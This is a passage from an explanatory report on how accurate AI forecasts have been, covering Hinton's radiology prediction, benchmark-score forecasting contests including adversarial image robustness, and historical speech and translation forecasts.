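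The Swedish MASAI trial gave a modern system a much harder test. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening in which an AI system rated each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms rated 10, and one read the rest.

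*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. Finding more cancers at screening would be less reassuring if more also appeared before the next appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 of these later cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but by the trial's standard the result ruled out a rate more than 20 percent higher with AI. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women.

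The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Sánchez points out that it also did not establish how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

MASAI supports a good part of Hinton's capability claim for mammograms. A 44 percent cut in workload leaves about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, so the AI took over most of the second radiologist's work. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The trial compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists, so it does not show that the AI alone would have done better than radiologists.

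### More radiologists, and better paid

The employment claim was clearly wrong. According to an economist quoted by Fortune (2026), the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, and there is a "huge shortage". Mousa reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, that vacancy rates were the highest ever, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48 percent more than in 2015. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, a large American medical centre, has grown by 55 percent since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400. Mayo's growth is far above the national rate.

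People who followed Hinton's advice could have lost out. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knew a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like his. Someone who started radiology training in 2016 would have finished in the early 2020s and had little trouble finding work.

Some people made better forecasts at the time. A month after Hinton spoke, the radiologist Keith Dreyer told his profession's main American conference that AI would augment radiologists rather than make them obsolete, according to RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016). A radiologist has an interest in believing this, but Gans and his fellow economists reached a similar view in their book *Prediction Machines*. They listed five of radiologists' tasks that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling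 the machine when they had information it lacked.

### How Hinton revised the forecast

Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In an interview that July, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had expected AI to interpret most medical images within about five years, "with radiologists just checking up on them". He now thought he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession was. Taken literally, that would move the date to 2031, but he declined to commit to an exact figure.

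This version differs from what he said in 2016. A machine can "do better than radiologists" without any hospital using it, while a forecast that AI will interpret most images is about adoption. "Stop training radiologists" is also hard to reconcile with the view that radiologists would still check the machine's work and advise patients, since those radiologists would need training.

By June 2026 Hinton was more critical of himself. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), an interview with Big Technology, he called the forecast "a bad prediction". He said he had not considered that cheaper readings would lead doctors to order more scans, and that he had known too little about the job. His idea of a radiologist came from a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans.

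### From a finding to a job

Most radiology software looks for one finding on one kind of scan. According to Mousa, about 60 percent of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but those diseases account for only a minority of American scans. A radiologist who wanted help with a day's work would have to switch between dozens of programs and know which one to use for each question. The programs can also make mistakes when a scan shows something that wasn't in their training data, and one radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

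Developers need many examples of a finding to train a network to detect it, and rare conditions provide few. Zech and colleagues counted only 227 hernias among the 112,120 X-rays in the NIH collection used to train CheXNeXt, and hernias were among the findings on which radiologists clearly outperformed the network. Scarcity cannot explain every weakness, though. The network did far worse than the radiologists on emphysema but not on pneumonia, even though the collection had more examples of emphysema.

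Reading scans is also only part of the job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If software did all the reading and the other work per scan stayed the same, the same staff could handle about 56 percent more scans. Demand grew by more than that when American hospitals replaced film with digital images. Radiologists became much faster, but scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

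The 36 percent figure is old and does not apply to every radiologist. One reader of Mousa's article replied that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images, much like Hinton's student. Their jobs would be at far greater risk if software could read scans without a radiologist.

Law and insurance make that harder. American regulators require a doctor to read the scan when software only assists, and they set a much higher standard for software that works alone. Its maker has to show that it will reject images that are blurred or outside the range it can handle. Many malpractice insurers will not cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm many patients. These rules may be holding back systems that are already good enough. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal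 of radiologists" now. The AuntMinnie opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this. The Swedish trial does not settle the disagreement, because it kept a radiologist on every case.

Keeping a doctor in charge does not remove all the risk either. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable than people on average will make some mistakes they would not, so radiologists have to judge each of its decisions. But Sánchez found experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

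### Was he nearly right about the images?

A defender of Hinton could say his forecast about machines was close and only his conclusion about jobs was wrong. CheXNeXt and MASAI support the claim about machines for particular tasks, but a radiologist has to read whatever images arrive. Researchers can test the broader claim with general models, which accept any image and answer questions about it, without building a separate program for every finding.

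AI models' results in 2025 depended heavily on the test. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for Zero-Shot Multimodal Medical Reasoning in Radiology and Radiation Oncology* (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with its predecessor GPT-4o. GPT-5 was up to 20 percentage points more accurate on questions about radiology images, with the largest gain on chest images. It also correctly answered 136 of 150 questions written in the style of a medical physics exam, above the estimated human pass mark. That exam tests knowledge a specialist needs, but passing it does not show that a model can read scans.

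*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared AI models with doctors on difficult cases. GPT-5, the best of the models, diagnosed 30 percent correctly, while board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83 percent. Radiologists in training also did better than the models. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study in which OpenAI's o1 scored 59 percent on a radiology society's published "Case of the Day" challenges, which was not significantly different from the experts' score.

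On this evidence, Hinton's five-year forecast was wrong for radiology as a whole. Nine years after he spoke, a leading general model was still far behind specialists on hard cases. His ten-year hedge is harder to judge, because GPT-5 is now more than a year old and its score may be a poor guide to the models of October 2026.

Hinton expects AI to keep improving because it can learn from far more scans than any radiologist will see. Evidence from mammography is mixed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one system on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. Both versions gave that score to about 45 percent of cancers that appeared between screenings. The researchers suggest that accuracy from images alone may be reaching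 a plateau, though comparing two versions of one product cannot establish that.

In 2026 Hinton still expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted in "a few very tricky cases". The low score on *Radiology's Last Exam* does not rule this out, because the test contained only difficult cases, and he now expects radiologists to help with some of those. But an AI that reads routine scans without a radiologist must also recognise which scans are not routine, and a test with no routine scans cannot measure that.

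## Forecasts since 2021 of test scores and of robustness

People still argue about whether machines have met the 2016 milestones because the descriptions are vague. A forecast of the best score on a published test by a given date is easier to judge. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest in which forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any system would reach on four tests by 30 June in each of the next four years. In one test, a program deliberately alters pictures to fool the system, so we can compare forecasts of robustness with forecasts of accuracy on the other tests.

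The forecasters gave probabilities for the whole range of possible scores and earned money for accuracy. The table shows their central forecasts for June 2022.

| Test | Forecast | Result | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| School and university exam questions (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
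| Classifying altered pictures (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The forecasters had not expected machines to solve half the mathematics problems until 2025. The mathematics and exam results both fell outside the ranges they had been 90 percent sure of. The other two results were near the edge of the forecasts but not wildly unlikely.

Hypermind's forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average prize was about $20 per question. The website also limited how wide a range they could give. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate mathematics forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Samotsvety's software had no such limit, and the group gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3 percent even by 2026.

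The mathematics result also depended partly on luck. It came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which its developers announced on the day the forecasts fell due. If they had announced it a day later, the record would still have been about 7 percent and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have counted as too high, although it would have been clear that same week that the forecast was far too low.

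### Accuracy when a program tries to fool the machine

CIFAR-10 is the collection of small photographs that Karpathy sorted by hand in 2011. In the altered-image test, an attacking program may change every colour value in a photograph by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people usually don't notice. The program searches for changes that make the machine give the wrong label. The machine gets credit for a photograph only if its label is still right after the search.

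The score therefore measures something close to the machine's worst case. A machine that recognises a horse under all but one in a million of the permitted changes would almost certainly pass if somebody altered the photograph at random, but it fails this test if the program finds an exception. Blur, odd angles and poor light, which trouble image systems in ordinary use, are a different problem because nobody selects them to cause an error.

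The usual defence is adversarial training, in which researchers alter the training pictures as an attacker would and train the network on them. A common form takes about nine times as much computation per training step. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 networks trained this way with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network was right on 75.28 percent of altered pictures and 93.6 percent of unaltered ones, while the best ordinary network scored 99.5 percent on unaltered pictures. Some of that gap comes from differences in design, but the 41 CIFAR-10 networks that could be compared with an ordinary network of exactly the same design were still, on average, 7.9 points less accurate on unaltered pictures.

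### Why robustness improved slowly

Companies were already building larger language models for other purposes, and these models also did better on exams. Steinhardt's review of the second year's forecasts, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), attributes the rise in exam scores mainly to this increase in scale. Robustness to altered pictures has required separate, expensive training, and developers who care mostly about accuracy on unaltered pictures have little reason to pay for it.

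Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether scale would be enough to make networks robust too. They trained networks of different sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures and fitted a formula to the results. The formula splits a network's error into one part that shrinks as the network grows, another that shrinks as the training set grows, and a remainder that depends on the quality of the pictures. It predicts that accuracy on altered pictures will rise slowly and level off near 90 percent.

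People also seem to level off near 90 percent. In a small experiment, volunteers looked at altered pictures that had fooled the researchers' best network. The attack had changed about a tenth of these pictures so much that people no longer agreed with the original label, which was supposed to be the right answer. The gap between the best machine and a person is then about 15 points rather than 25, and anyone who forecasts a perfect score is expecting machines to do better than people can.

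Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching the human level with existing methods would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, even with unlimited training pictures. Their best network, which scored 74 percent, had used a little over 10<sup>21</sup>, so the estimate is hundreds of millions of times higher. They estimated that 25,000 leading AI chips would take about 3,000 years to do that many operations.

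That estimate explains why robustness was slow to improve, but it does not predict when the weakness will end, because it assumes that training methods stay roughly the same. Any extrapolation of the ImageNet scores in 2011 made the same assumption. The researchers concluded that progress would need more efficient training and better network designs.

### The altered-image score since 2022

Forecasters expected the best score to be 70.4 percent in June 2022, but it didn't pass that level until 2023, about a year later. In mathematics, machines had nearly reached the score forecast for 2025 by 2022.

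In 2024 the best score on altered pictures rose to 74 percent and then to 75.28 percent, which was still the highest in Bunzel's comparison of July 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead gives first place to the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues. Progress may have stalled for two years, but the evidence is limited, because Bunzel took the networks from RobustBench, a public ranking whose 98 entries for this test all date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers may have run out of ideas, moved on to other problems or stopped submitting their results.

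The date at which machines match people depends heavily on whether a forecaster counts the two years from mid-2024 to July 2026. If we date the score of 75.28 percent to mid-2024 and stop there, it had risen by about 4.3 points a year since June 2022, and a straight line reaches 90 percent in late 2027. Including the next two years lowers the rate to about 2.1 points a year and moves the date to 2033. Neither date is very reliable, because the formula fitted in 2024 implies that each further point will be harder to gain.

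### How much one contest can show

Steinhardt found the first-year results somewhat worrying because abilities seemed to be improving quickly while safety-related properties such as robustness improved slowly. But only one of the four tests measured robustness, and its result was 3.8 points below the forecast, which the forecasters had considered reasonably possible. The two large surprises were both on text tests. The fairest comparison is between the robustness and video recognition tests, which both used images. The contrast there is small, since video recognition beat its forecast by only 2.3 points.

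The large surprises were also not independent, because better language models raised both scores. The contest is good evidence that forecasters in 2021 underestimated language models, but weak evidence that people generally expect brittleness to end sooner than it does.

Forecasters who expect little change can also look better than they are. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2 percent chance of happening. If that is the yearly chance, the catastrophe takes 50 years on average to happen, and until then people who correctly say 2 percent have a slightly worse record than people who say it won't happen. Someone who expected the mathematics score to stay at 7 percent would have looked right until Minerva was announced. Similarly, we can't judge from two years without a new record on altered pictures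 whether someone who forecast no progress had good reasons.

### After the first surprise

Some forecasters adjusted quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023. The best mathematics score in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, slightly below his median forecast, and the best exam score was somewhat above his median for that test. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's revised mathematics forecast was also good, but the exam result was again far outside the range its forecasters expected. Their median exam forecast in July 2022 was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2 percent.

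Even this kind of question leaves some room for dispute. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3 percent on the mathematics problems. This result would not have counted even before the deadline, because the rules did not allow calculators.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields) predicted machines' mathematics scores for 2024. In the first stage, the superforecasters were 95 percent sure that the score would be no higher than 55 percent, but machines had passed 55 percent by June 2023. Some superforecasters may not have known about Minerva, which appeared around the time they submitted their answers.

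Both groups raised their forecasts in the final stage, and the AI experts' median for 2024 was 80 percent. In August 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that the mathematics score would exceed the superforecasters' revised upper limit, and a 15 percent chance that it would exceed the AI experts' limit. The superforecasters had given only a 5 percent chance of exceeding their own limit. This compares one forecast with another, so it does not prove either group wrong, but the Metaculus forecasters had an extra year of information. Steinhardt ranked the AI experts above the superforecasters and put Hypermind last.

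By contrast, a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, cites this analysis.

### Forecasts for 2025

In a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, 421 people predicted scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the results. The first row gives scores relative to human experts, who score 1.

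| Test | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were 20 points too low for cybersecurity, almost 13 points too low for computer tasks, and 7 points too high for software. The other two were almost exactly right. These forecasters mostly expected fast progress, and half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their accuracy is therefore poor evidence about what AI researchers in general expected.

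Some respondents had predicted a high software score because results on a test often rise quickly once they start to climb. Faults in the test may have slowed this rise. Epoch AI doubted this, as separate analyses suggested that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems were faulty. In February 2026, however, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 of the 500 problems in the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The forecast of 88 percent may therefore have been wrong more because of faults in the test than because it misjudged the models' abilities.

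The forecasters were less accurate about revenue and public opinion than about test scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress by the AI Futures Project, was further off on the software test. According to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario predicted a score of 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the best result was 74.5 percent. No system had reached 85 percent by the end of the year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress has been about 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted.

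Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its writer made in mid-January about the year ahead. One was about how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a person, a machine could complete with a 50% success rate. By early March, that forecast already seemed clearly too low.

### A standing panel of experts

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed more than 300 experts every month, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the early questions concern 2030 or 2040, so it is too soon to score them, but one forecast already looks too cautious. Only 23 percent of the experts thought that by the end of 2030 machines would do so well on FrontierMath that the test could no longer distinguish between the best systems. By the end of 2025 the best score had reached 40.7 percent, up from 2 percent about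 a year earlier. The institute said in 2026 that recent test scores suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The experts predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose a scenario with very rapid progress by 2030 as the closest match to reality. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance that the scenario would happen. But someone could be almost certain that it would not happen and still expect 23 percent of colleagues to choose it. The institute corrected its wording in November 2025 after readers pointed this out.

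None of the AI Digest questions concerned speech, translation or image recognition. A forecast of a test score covers a weakness only if the test contains the conditions that cause it. The institute has also asked about weaknesses more directly, by having panellists list the cognitive limitations of AI in their own words and turning the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next round.

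## Whether the errors run in one direction

Forecasts of speech, translation and image recognition milestones have been both too early and too late, and the verdict often depends on what a judge accepts as success. The table compares nineteen forecasts, including two from the 2021 contest on test scores. It gives the expected wait and the actual wait under a lenient and a strict resolution, in whole years. The number in brackets is the actual wait divided by the expected one, so a ratio above 1 means the forecast date was too early and a ratio below 1 means it was too late. A plus sign means machines had not reached the milestone when it was last judged, so the ratio may still rise.

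| Forecast | About | Made | Expected wait | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe as well as a person | Ability | 1997 | 23 | 19 (0.8) | 29+ (1.3+) |
| Transcribe as well as a person | Ability | 2009 | 26 | 7 (0.3) | 17+ (0.7+) |
| Pass as human for ten minutes on the telephone | Ability | 1997 | 53 | 29 (0.5) | 29+ (0.5+) |
| Translating telephones | Ability | 2003 | 27 | 11 (0.4) | 18+ (0.7+) |
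| Transcribe accented speech in noise | Ability | 2016 | 8 | 6 (0.8) | 10+ (1.3+) |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | Ability | 2016 | 8 | 8 (1.0) | 10+ (1.3+) |
| Group unfamiliar images | Ability | 2016 | 7 | 5 (0.7) | 7 (1.0) |
| Make a video from a new angle | Ability | 2016 | 12 | 5 (0.4) | 10+ (0.8+) |
| Outperform radiologists (Hinton) | Ability | 2016 | 5 | 2 (0.4) | 9+ (1.8+) |
| Solve half the competition mathematics problems | Ability | 2021 | 4 | 1 (0.3) | 1 (0.3) |
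| Classify 70% of altered pictures | Ability | 2021 | 1 | 2 (2.0) | 2 (2.0) |
| Dictation on half of new PCs | Use | 1997 | 3 | 10 (3.3) | 23 (7.7) |
| Most telephone menus accept speech | Use | 1997 | 5 | 15+ (3.0+) | 24 (4.8) |
| Voice recognition common at home | Use | 1997 | 10 | 17 (1.7) | 25 (2.5) |
| Automatic captions pervasive | Use | 1997 | 13 | 13 (1.0) | 24+ (1.8+) |
| Flights normally booked by talking to a machine | Use | 1997 | 10 | 24+ (2.4+) | 24+ (2.4+) |
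| Voice control in cars as common as power windows | Use | 1997 | 10 | 24+ (2.4+) | 24+ (2.4+) |
| Most text dictated (Kurzweil) | Use | 1999 | 10 | 27+ (2.7+) | 27+ (2.7+) |
| Translating telephones in common use (Kurzweil) | Use | 1999 | 10 | 15 (1.5) | 22+ (2.2+) |

Respondents to the 2021 ASRU survey, who were strict judges, assessed most of the older speech forecasts. Subtracting the year allowed for building a system would shorten the actual wait for each of the four tasks from the 2016 survey.

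In 1997 speech researchers expected human-level transcription in 23 years. Whether that forecast was too early or too late depends on what counts as reaching the milestone. If Microsoft's 2016 parity claim counts, the wait was 19 years, so the forecast was four years too late and the ratio of actual to forecast wait is 0.83. If Whisper counts, the wait was 25 years, so the forecast was two years too early and the ratio is 1.09. On the strictest reading, which requires transcribing any accent in loud noise, the milestone has not been reached after 29 years, so the forecast was at least six years too early and the ratio is at least 1.26.

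The same people expected dictation on half of new PCs within three years. It took ten if Windows Vista counts, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait is 3.3. According to Moore and Marxer, the median respondent in 2021 dated it to 2020, which would make the wait 23 years and the ratio 7.7. A seven-year error would be modest in a 23-year forecast, but it is more than twice the length of this one. Ratios account for the length of the forecast, though a small error in a very short forecast can produce a large ratio. The forecast about altered pictures was off by only about a year, but its ratio is 2.

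### Too late in general

The direction of the errors depends on what was forecast and how strictly the forecast is resolved. On the lenient resolutions, nine of the eleven forecasts about ability were too late (a ratio below 1). On the strict ones, only the mathematics forecast was certainly too late, while five were too early, one was on time and four are undecided. None of the eight forecasts about common use was too late on either resolution.

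The full list of 32 tasks from 2016 doesn't show a general tendency to predict milestones too early or too late either. When Levermore lengthened the researchers' predicted waits by a factor of only 1.2, their Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.25, and when he shortened them by the same factor, it worsened to 0.24. He judged that machines had progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

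Studies of other technologies disagree about the usual direction. Fye (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasters overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it. Experts best predicted whether something would happen, while quantitative methods best predicted when. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* holds that forecasts are generally far too optimistic, with computers and mobile telephones among the exceptions. Both claims are hard to check. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concludes that we can learn little from past forecasting exercises, because forecasters worded their predictions vaguely, seldom stated their confidence and often had weak incentives to be right. It also finds Fye's comparison with random guessing unconvincing.

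The same forecasters can err in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament whose answers are now known. The experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

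### Too late about tests, too early about common use

Forecasters may give dates that are too late for what machines can do in a test and too early for when people will use them. This narrower explanation fits the table better. If we judge their statements about ability leniently, the same speech researchers made both errors in 1997, so differences between groups of forecasters cannot explain the contrast.

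But they also expected the common uses within 3 to 13 years and the two feats of human-level performance in 23 and 53 years. Perhaps people's forecasts are too early for milestones that seem near and too late for those that seem distant. The later rows count somewhat against this, because several short-range forecasts about ability were also too late when resolved leniently.

The 2009 survey shows the same pattern. Respondents expected every mobile device to have built-in speech recognition by 2019 and mobile speech applications to earn $10 billion by 2020. By 2021 the median dates had moved to 2025 and 2028. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found something similar in much older American predictions, which were significantly less accurate about the effects of technology than about the technological changes themselves.

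One reason is that competing technologies improve too. Since 1971 the Japanese government has regularly asked experts when particular technologies will arrive. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how later panels judged these forecasts. When a predicted technology failed to arrive, the panels blamed an alternative technology more often in computing and communications than in other fields. They sometimes blamed low need. In 1977 the experts expected programming by voice to become practical by 1996, but the panel that checked in 2009 marked it unrealised for that reason. There was similarly little need to book flights by voice once people could book them on the web.

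The forecast for altered pictures does not fit this explanation, because it concerned purely a test and predicted too early a date. Revenue does not fit either, since the AI Digest forecasters came much closer on most test scores for 2025 than on AI companies' revenue, which they put far too low. One participant, writing at Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about scores and much too pessimistic about revenue, and noted that this was the reverse of the conventional wisdom. By then people were already paying for these products, so forecasters had to estimate how fast an existing habit would spread, whereas the 1990s forecasts required people to give up typing.

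### Just before a change of method

Forecasters may predict milestones too late when a better method is about to appear, and too early otherwise. The 2009 speech survey fits this pattern well. Its respondents answered two years before Microsoft's gains from neural networks, and their forecasts have one of the lowest ratios in the table. The forecasts about altered pictures fit too, since no new method appeared and progress was slower than forecast.

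Yokoo gives a starker example from biology. In 1971, Japanese experts expected laboratory animals to be cloned from body cells by 2000. In the 1997 survey, experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Researchers announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after that questionnaire. The 1971 forecast was about three years too late, and the 1997 forecast was eighteen years too late, even though it was made 26 years closer to the event. Yokoo partly blames the method, because a median hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

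Three forecasts do not fit this pattern. Researchers kept the same basic methods for more than a decade after the 1997 forecast of human-level transcription, so it should have been clearly too early, but it was slightly too late on the lenient resolution. The mathematics forecast is an exception because the record came from further training of a kind of model that forecasters already knew. In 2016, neural networks were about to replace the older methods of machine translation, yet the lenient ratio for that task is 1.0.

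Even where this explanation works, a forecaster can't use it to choose a date, as the ImageNet scores of 2011 showed.

### A similar distance whenever asked

The last explanation is that forecasters tend to name a number of years that sounds right, a habit that may also have shaped the ASRU and 2016 surveys. Alexander compares it to Platt's Law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away.

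A habit of always answering "in ten years" would produce errors in both directions. Suppose the machine arrives in 2022. The ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait would be 2.4 for a survey in 1998, 1.8 for 2004, 1.2 for 2010 and 0.6 for 2016. Someone who looked only at the first survey would conclude that researchers are too optimistic, and someone who looked only at the last would think them too cautious.

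The median waits in the ASRU surveys, in years, show both the habit and its limits.

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice control in cars | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Automatic transcripts of courts and parliaments | 23 | 17 | 21 | 15 | 9 |
| Transcribe as well as a person | 23 | 27 | 26 | 15 | 9 |
| Ten minutes on the telephone | 53 | 47 | 41 | 20 | 9 |

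Voice control in cars fits the explanation almost perfectly, and so does a medical example from Yokoo. In the surveys of 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992, experts expected a way to stop cancer from spreading in 16, 17, 15 and 15 years, taking the earlier date when two fields answered. But the telephone statement doesn't fit, because respondents gave the same year, 2050, in three surveys and then a much earlier one. The date for court transcripts also stayed the same, at 2030, from 2009 to 2021. The agreement in the last column may just reflect respondents' preference for round numbers.

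The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. One question in the 2016 survey was when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. Another was when they could do so for every occupation, and the median answer was 2138. That change of wording nearly tripled the wait, so correcting an expert's forecast by a factor of 1.5 is of little use.

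### Nineteen forecasts, far fewer surprises

If the eleven forecasts about ability were independent and each equally likely to be too early or too late, nine or more would be too late only about 3 percent of the time. But they are far from independent, because all nine that were too late on the lenient resolutions underestimated neural networks. If there were only two separate surprises, say deep learning around 2011 and large language models a decade later, there would be a one in four chance that both made forecasts too late. The eight forecasts about use also share a cause. They all date from 1997 to 1999, and most assumed that people would rather talk to a machine than type or press buttons.

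The table's omissions also make forecasters look more cautious than they were. It leaves out Dostert's 1954 forecast of useful machine translation in five years, because the wording is too loose to give a date of success. Twelve years later, ALPAC still saw no prospect of success without human editing, so by its standard the ratio was at least 2.4. The table also leaves out four tasks from the 2016 survey that judges considered unmet in 2023 and that nobody has clearly settled since.

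People discuss speech and image recognition partly because machines became good at them. The 2016 respondents expected machines to fold laundry by late 2021, and Alexander judged that milestone still unmet in 2023, so a similar report on laundry folding would give a different impression. Computing may also be an unusual field. Albright (2002) had experts judge 100 technology forecasts for 2000 from a 1967 book. The experts judged about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* likewise found forecasts about information technologies significantly more accurate than those about physical ones.

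Judges disagree even about well-known forecasters. Kurzweil put his own success rate at 86 percent, while Luu put it at 7 percent. Many of the ratios above would change if someone else decided when each milestone was reached.

### Dating the end of a weakness

Speech recognisers still have trouble when several people talk at once, as the recordings of nurses' home visits showed. A forecast that "AI will soon handle overlapping speech" would lead to the same disputes as the 2016 milestones. A more useful forecast would have to specify which recordings to use, which people to compare the machine with, and how to count errors.

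For example, a system might have to transcribe 20 hours of unpublished, unrehearsed English conversation, recorded by one microphone in the middle of a table. Each recording has four to six speakers, and two or more of them talk at once for at least a fifth of the speaking time. Twenty people with no transcription training transcribe the same recordings and may replay each passage three times. The system passes if its word error rate is no higher than the median person's. A word counts as wrong if the system assigns it to the wrong speaker.

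A system could pass this test and still be unreliable. Suppose its error rate is 10 percent in nine meetings and 60 percent in the tenth. The average is 15 percent, which beats a person who gets 18 percent wrong every time, but nobody could rely on the tenth transcript. A second milestone could therefore require the system to match the median person in at least 95 of 100 new rooms, with accents and noise levels that the testers had fixed beforehand. The ASRU statement about courts and parliaments could serve as a third milestone, for common use, if it also specified what share of them must publish transcripts that nobody has corrected.

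Suppose specialists in October 2026 give the test an even chance of being passed within five years. The lenient ratios for ability run from 0.3 to 2.0, so the range is one and a half to ten years, or spring 2028 to late 2036. The strict ratios, for dependable performance, have the same lowest value, but many of them are still rising, so a forecaster should assign more probability to dates after 2036. If the specialists also expected common use within five years, ratios of 1.0 to 7.7 would give a range from 2031 to about 2065. These ranges show how far similar forecasts have missed, but they are not 90 percent intervals, which can't be estimated from nineteen related cases.

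### Earlier or later than the experts' date

The best reason to expect AI to pass the test sooner than experts say is that recent experts have kept underestimating test scores, even after earlier surprises. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to the outcomes that occurred on four measures of AI progress, and superforecasters gave 9.7 percent. One of those outcomes was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had thought only 2.3 percent likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

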